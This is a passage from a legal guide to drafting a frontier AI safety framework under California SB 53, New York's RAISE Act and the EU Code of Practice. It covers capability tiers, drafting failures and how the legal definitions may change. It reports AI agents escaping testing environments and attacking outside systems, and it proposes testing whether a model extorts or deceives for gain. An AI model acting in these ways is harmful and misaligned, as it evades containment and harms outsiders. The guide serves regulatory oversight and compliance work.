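> Clause 3 (biological tier B1). A model reaches B1 unless a controlled trial rules out that it raises novices' success rate at any critical step in making or releasing a biological weapon by ten percentage points or more. The comparison group has internet access but no foundation model. A model also reaches B1 if independent specialists conclude that it could help a trained scientist make an attack significantly more harmful.
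>
> Clause 4 (cyber tier C1). A model reaches C1 if it takes over the Company's test network without human help in at least five of 50 attempts, or if people with ordinary computer training succeed at least twice as often with the model as without it.
>
> Clause 5 (decision). The Company does not release a model that has reached B1 or C1, or use it extensively internally, until the Chief Risk Officer confirms in writing that its safeguards have passed the tests in Annex A. "Extensively" means by more than 20 employees, or for any task that runs unsupervised for more than an hour.
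>
> Clause 6 (outside evaluators). At least 20 business days before releasing a model, the Company gives two independent evaluators access to it with and without its safeguards. The Chief Risk Officer answers any serious finding in writing before deciding on release. If the Company cannot find two qualified evaluators, it publishes the reason and what it did instead.
>
> Clause 7 (incidents). The Company discovers an incident when its incident team has facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred.
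>
> Schedule 2, clause 1 (development). Clause 5 of the core also applies to further development of a model.
>
> Schedule 2, clause 2 (manipulation). A model reaches M1 if people who talk with it change their views on a political question as much as people who talk with trained campaigners, and M2 if they change their views three times as much. This schedule is not part of the Company's framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

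Clause 2 incorporates the statutory definitions, so a drafter cannot accidentally omit serious injuries or change "more than 50" to "at least 50". But an engineer cannot use the clause without looking up three laws. An annex can explain the definitions in plain language, as long as it states that the laws prevail.

Clause 7 covers the term "discover", which California leaves undefined. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define such terms, because discovery starts the reporting deadline. The clause uses New York's wording, under which the deadline can start with a reasonable belief, so one rule should work in both states.

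The first clause of Schedule 2 shows why schedules are useful. The Code requires a signatory to stop developing a model if the risk is unacceptable, while SB 53's fourth topic covers only the decision to release a model or use it extensively. Putting the promise to stop development in the core would add it to the state framework for no legal reason.

Manipulation has two tiers because a capable model may already be as persuasive as a campaigner. If Model C has reached M1 but not M2, then M2 meets the requirement for a tier the model has not reached. The schedule would still need acceptance criteria and safeguards for M1.

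### Trying the clauses on hard cases

The company next tests its draft on cases near the edge of a definition. A model that could help with a pathogen release likely to kill 45 people is easy to classify, because B1 does not depend on the number of victims.

The draft fails in the case where a model, acting without supervision, buys a bank's confidential records and extorts $1.2 billion. Clause 2 includes this risk, but no tier in Schedule 1 measures it. The company has to add one, perhaps based on whether Model C threatens or deceives people for gain when told to raise money in a simulated business. It should run that test without telling the model to obey the law, because a criminal user would not tell it to.

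The second half of clause 4 covers a cyberattack directed by a criminal gang, but the state laws probably do not. The drafter may not have noticed that putting clause 4 in the core extends this promise to California and New York, when the company could have limited it to the EU. The company can move that half to Schedule 2 if it wants the least exposure. Keeping it in the core seems preferable, because the company has to run the test for Model C anyway and the public would otherwise not learn of it.

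In the last case, the company starts training a new model, Model D, with a planned 2 × 10^26 operations, and staff begin to use an early version inside the company. Clause 1 lists only Models B and C, so the draft would not cover Model D until someone amended it. SB 53 requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, so the clause should cover "every frontier model the Company develops", with the current names in an annex. For the same reason, it should state that the company will add Model A to Schedule 2 before further training takes the model past 10^25 FLOP, not just that the company will recalculate the figure.

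### Common failures

Most drafting failures leave traces in the text, which a reviewer can find without any knowledge of machine learning.

| Failure | How a reviewer can spot it |
|---|---|
| The framework paraphrases a definition and changes it | Apply it to 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries in one incident, which the state laws cover |
| It uses New York's repealed terms | Search for "critical harm" and "large developer" |
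| A threshold is not measurable | Give two people the same test results and see whether they assign the same tier |
| The company's models have already reached every tier | Compare the tiers with the latest model report |
| A tier has no consequence | Trace each tier to a test, a safeguard and a named decision-maker |
| Manipulation has a heading but no tier | Check all four of the Code's specified risks for a measurable tier |
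| The company promises more than it does | Search for "all", "always" and "every", then ask for the records |
| The company promises almost nothing | Cross out every sentence that depends on "may" or "where appropriate", and see which of the ten topics still have content |
| A key word has no definition | Look for "discover", "extensively" and "substantially modified" |
| The requirement table is wrong | Follow each row to its clause and check that the clause deals with the topic |
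| Template text remains | Search for square brackets |

When revising the wording found in the searches for "always" and "may", a lawyer can easily replace a promise that is too strict with one that is too vague, or the reverse. For instance, a company that cannot test every model every month might change "will test every model" to "may test models where appropriate". It would do better to promise a test before each release and after each major round of training, if it can keep that promise.

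The hardest failure to find is staff not following a clear, complete framework. To check for this, an internal reviewer can choose one recent release, ask for the test results, the written decision and the evaluators' reports, and compare their dates with the release date. If the Chief Risk Officer signed the approval a week after the model went on sale, the company has broken clause 5, even if the safeguards were good.

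## Updating the framework when the definitions change

A framework can go out of date when legislators or regulators change the definitions, or when the company crosses an existing threshold by training a larger model or increasing its revenue.

### Who can change each definition

| Definition | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block |
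| EU definition of systemic risk | Parliament and Council | Ordinary EU legislation |
| EU rules for counting compute and for modified models | European Commission | Revised guidelines |
| California's frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | State legislature | A new statute, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| California's catastrophic risk | State legislature | A new statute, with no yearly recommendations |
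| All of New York's definitions | State legislature | A new statute, with yearly recommendations from the state office starting in 2028 |

New York's definitions match California's now, but they could diverge because New York copied California's wording instead of referring to California's act. If California raised its compute threshold, New York's would stay at 10^26 until New York's legislators changed it.

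### California's yearly review

The California Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. SB 53 gives it an aim for each of the three definitions it reviews. "Frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover the well-resourced ones. The department must take five things into account:

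1. similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. whether people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that a definition will cover them
4. how simple it is to work out who is covered
5. whether outsiders can verify the answer

Catastrophic risk is not one of the three definitions, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion have no scheduled review.

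The department accepted comments until the end of May 2026. It said it might publish all of them with the senders' names, which would show what developers want changed. As of 7 August 2026, California's register of agency reports listed no filed report under its entry for the recommendations, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The aim for the definition of "frontier model" could push the threshold up. As the leading models grow, a fixed threshold of 10^26 covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. A department that took this aim literally might recommend 10^27, which would exclude Model C even if that model could still help someone make a pathogen.

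Other changes may reach the Legislature sooner. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety laws after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and attacked outside systems. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like these.

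Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists among them state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. It also reports that legislators can propose new bills from 7 December.

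Neither account mentions a change to the definitions of the models, developers or catastrophic risks covered. The definition of a critical safety incident is the most likely to change. A company that applies the shortest deadline everywhere now has to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, and under the proposal it would have to meet California's 48-hour one. Its framework might also have to describe how it would shut a model down.

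### New York's rulemaking power

Under the New York State Senate text, the office within the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. The provision does not mention definitions.

The office can probably define terms that the act leaves undefined, such as "control", "serious injury" or "single incident", because it cannot apply the act without deciding what they mean. It might also be able to decide whether generating synthetic data counts towards training compute. But it almost certainly cannot change the 10^26 compute threshold or lower the casualty threshold, because a state agency's rule cannot contradict the statute that authorises it.

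The act's rules on incident reporting support this reading. The office may designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to New York's, and a developer may then follow that standard instead. The developer must declare that it is doing so and send the office copies of its federal reports. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates the New York act. Legislators evidently gave explicit, conditional permission where they wanted the office to be able to substitute another standard for the act's own.

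The National Law Review's account, which covers events up to mid-November 2026, describes a registration portal and guidance from the department but mentions no proposed rules. The guidance gives large frontier developers 30 days after each calendar quarter to file summaries of internal-use risk assessments. New York's Attorney General also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

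From 1 January 2028, the office must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it may recommend updates to any part of the act. Unlike California's Department of Technology, it can therefore propose a different definition of catastrophic risk.

Legislators can change definitions within three months. According to Mondaq, the bill that replaced New York's original definitions was introduced on 6 January 2026, and Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March. A company that waits until a bill is signed to study it may have little time left to rewrite its tests.

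### The EU's delegated acts

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three, so companies get some warning. The Commission can update the Annex 13 criteria for designating models in the same way.

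The Commission cannot use a delegated act to rewrite the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). But it can revise its own guidelines without a vote in Parliament or the Council, so the 30% tolerance, the one-third test for modified models and the rules on what to count could change sooner than the threshold.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged.

### Proposals for better coverage tests

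LawAI, a legal research institute, commented on the draft report of Newsom's expert group before SB 53 became law. It recommended four ways to keep definitions current: a statement of purpose in the law, periodic reviews, a capable body to make the updates, and the information and expertise that body needs.

California has the first two, but the Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature, and developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services rather than directly to the department. New York's office will receive such reports itself but can also only recommend changes to the definitions. The Commission comes closest to LawAI's model, since it receives compute notifications and model reports and can change the threshold.

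LawAI considers compute an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a promising complement. California could, for example, lower its compute threshold but cover only the models above it that show dangerous capabilities in testing. The law would then cover Model B if it proved dangerous, without covering every model of its size.

Newsom's expert group went further in its final report. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the group proposed considering a model's capabilities, risk level and downstream impact, such as the number of commercial users, with thresholds that legislators could adapt as technology changed.

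These tests would measure danger more closely than compute does, but a company cannot apply them before training, and under SB 53's criteria a test that can be applied before training is preferable. The Department of Technology therefore seems more likely to recommend a new compute threshold, or a second test alongside it, than to recommend dropping compute.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed another approach, which is to regulate the large businesses that develop the most powerful models instead of particular models or uses. It cited finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly and American regulators supervise the firms that sell them. Under such a law, a distilled model would not be exempt merely because its own training used little compute. Legislators would still have to define a large developer, and a revenue test would again miss a well-funded laboratory with few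 sales.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider the choice of which companies to cover one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, because acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed. They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which no training-compute threshold measures.

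The other report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument also somewhat supports rough but simple definitions, because a company covered by mistake loses little if it only has to disclose information, but could lose a lot if it needs the state's permission to release a model.

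### A federal definition

Congress had not enacted a federal definition by November 2026, when Governor Newsom said California was filling a vacuum left by Washington. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would override many state duties, was still pending in September.

Several federal proposals are competing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a White House executive order, a blueprint from OpenAI, and a draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, all from early June. In August, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress. The Center considers the framework voluntary in name only.

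SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as the act's purposes allow. The department need only consider federal guidance, so an unpublished voluntary framework would not bind it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its 10^26 threshold, alignment would not change California's compute threshold, although the bill's preemption clause could remove many of the duties attached to it.

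The scope of any federal preemption would matter a great deal to a drafter. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a weak federal law should displace no state law on frontier AI, and that even a strong one should displace only state rules on the specific functions Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or accrediting evaluators.

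Under a narrow law like that, a company would have to check each row of its requirement table and remove only the promises that no longer had a legal basis, rather than delete its whole state schedule.

### Reviewing and republishing the framework

The company should make one person responsible for updates, with a list of events that require a review.

| Event | What to check | When |
|---|---|---|
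| Planning a new training run | Compute under each law's counting rules | Before training; the EU notification is due within two weeks of learning that the run will pass the threshold |
| Further training of an existing model | The running total | Before the work starts |
| End of the calendar year | Revenue, including affiliates' | By 1 January, when a company's status can change |
| Change of control or transfer of a model | Affiliates, responsible legal entity and New York disclosure statement | Before the deal closes |
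| New statute, rule, guideline or court ruling | Every clause that uses the affected term | Before the change takes effect |
| Serious incident or near miss, including at a competitor | Scenarios, thresholds and safeguards | As soon as the facts are clear enough |
| A model reaches the highest tier | Whether the framework needs a higher one | Before the next release |

Both state acts also require a review at least once a year. The Code of Practice requires a signatory to assess its framework within 12 months of placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. A single yearly review can meet all three laws' requirements if it checks both the framework's text and whether the company follows it. January is convenient because the previous year's revenue is known and California's recommendations are due.

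If a large frontier developer makes a material modification to its framework, New York requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to Mondaq, California sets the same deadline. Neither act defines "material", but raising the biological threshold in clause 3 from ten percentage points to fifteen surely qualifies.

The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. The signatory must also give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. If the company approves a material change on Monday 1 March 2027, it should send the updated framework to the AI Office by 8 March and publish it by 31 March.

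Waiting until 31 March to publish a change could be a mistake if the change loosens a safeguard. Suppose the company relaxes clause 5 on 1 March and releases a model under the new rule on 10 March, while its website still shows the old rule. The company could argue that the acts allow 30 days to publish, but the Attorney General could reply that the published framework still applied and that the company had broken it. The company can avoid this dispute by publishing the change before relying on it.

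Clause 2 of the specimen framework defines catastrophic risk by reference to the two state acts, so if California widened its definition, the clause's meaning might change without anyone editing it. The clause should specify "as amended" so that readers know which version applies, and the company should publish a short notice whenever an amendment changes the meaning. The company must also check its thresholds, since a new definition could include a harm that none of its tests measures.

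The company should keep every old version of the framework, with the dates it applied, because a dispute may concern a release from two years earlier. If the company redacts a published version, New York requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years.

### If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26

Suppose the Commission adopts a delegated act that replaces 10^25 with 10^26 and changes nothing else. The company still has Model A at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, Model B at 4 × 10^25 and Model C at 1.1 × 10^26. Its framework would change as follows:

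| Part of the framework | Change |
|---|---|
| Clause 1, models | Remove Model B from the EU framework once its status is clear; raise the point at which the company adds Model A from 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Clause 2, harm | None, because Article 3(65) is the same |
| Clauses 3 and 4, biological and cyber tiers | None, because they measure ability |
| Clauses 5 to 7, decisions, evaluators and incidents | None |
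| Schedule 1, California and New York | None, because the state thresholds are separate |
| Schedule 2, EU | No new wording, but it now applies only to Model C |
| Requirement table and annexes | Replace any reference to 10^25 |

The company should not remove Model B on the day the Commission announces the change, because Parliament or the Council could still object and the delegated act might contain transitional rules. Even once the change takes effect, Model B would lose only the presumption of high-impact capabilities, and the Commission could still designate it. The company should ask the AI Office to confirm Model B's status and keep the reply.

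If Model B no longer fell under the EU rules, none of these laws would require a safety framework for it, because it is also below the state threshold. Its abilities would not have changed, so if its latest test results came close to the biological or cyber tier, the company would have good reason to keep testing it under a voluntary policy.

The change would also affect outsiders who modify a model but cannot find or estimate its training compute. The Commission's threshold for them would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider who spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on Model C would no longer normally become a provider. Model C's developer would then have more reason to consider outside modifications in its framework.

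Even with equal thresholds, the EU and state tests could give different results. Suppose another model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train and 2 × 10^25 to generate its private training data. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the new threshold, but the state total may be only 9 × 10^25.

A change in California alone would require more rewriting. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and New York did not, the company would no longer be a frontier developer under California law but would still need a framework for Model C in New York. Clause 1 treats the two state acts together, so the drafter would have to separate them and remove the claim that the document is the company's SB 53 framework.
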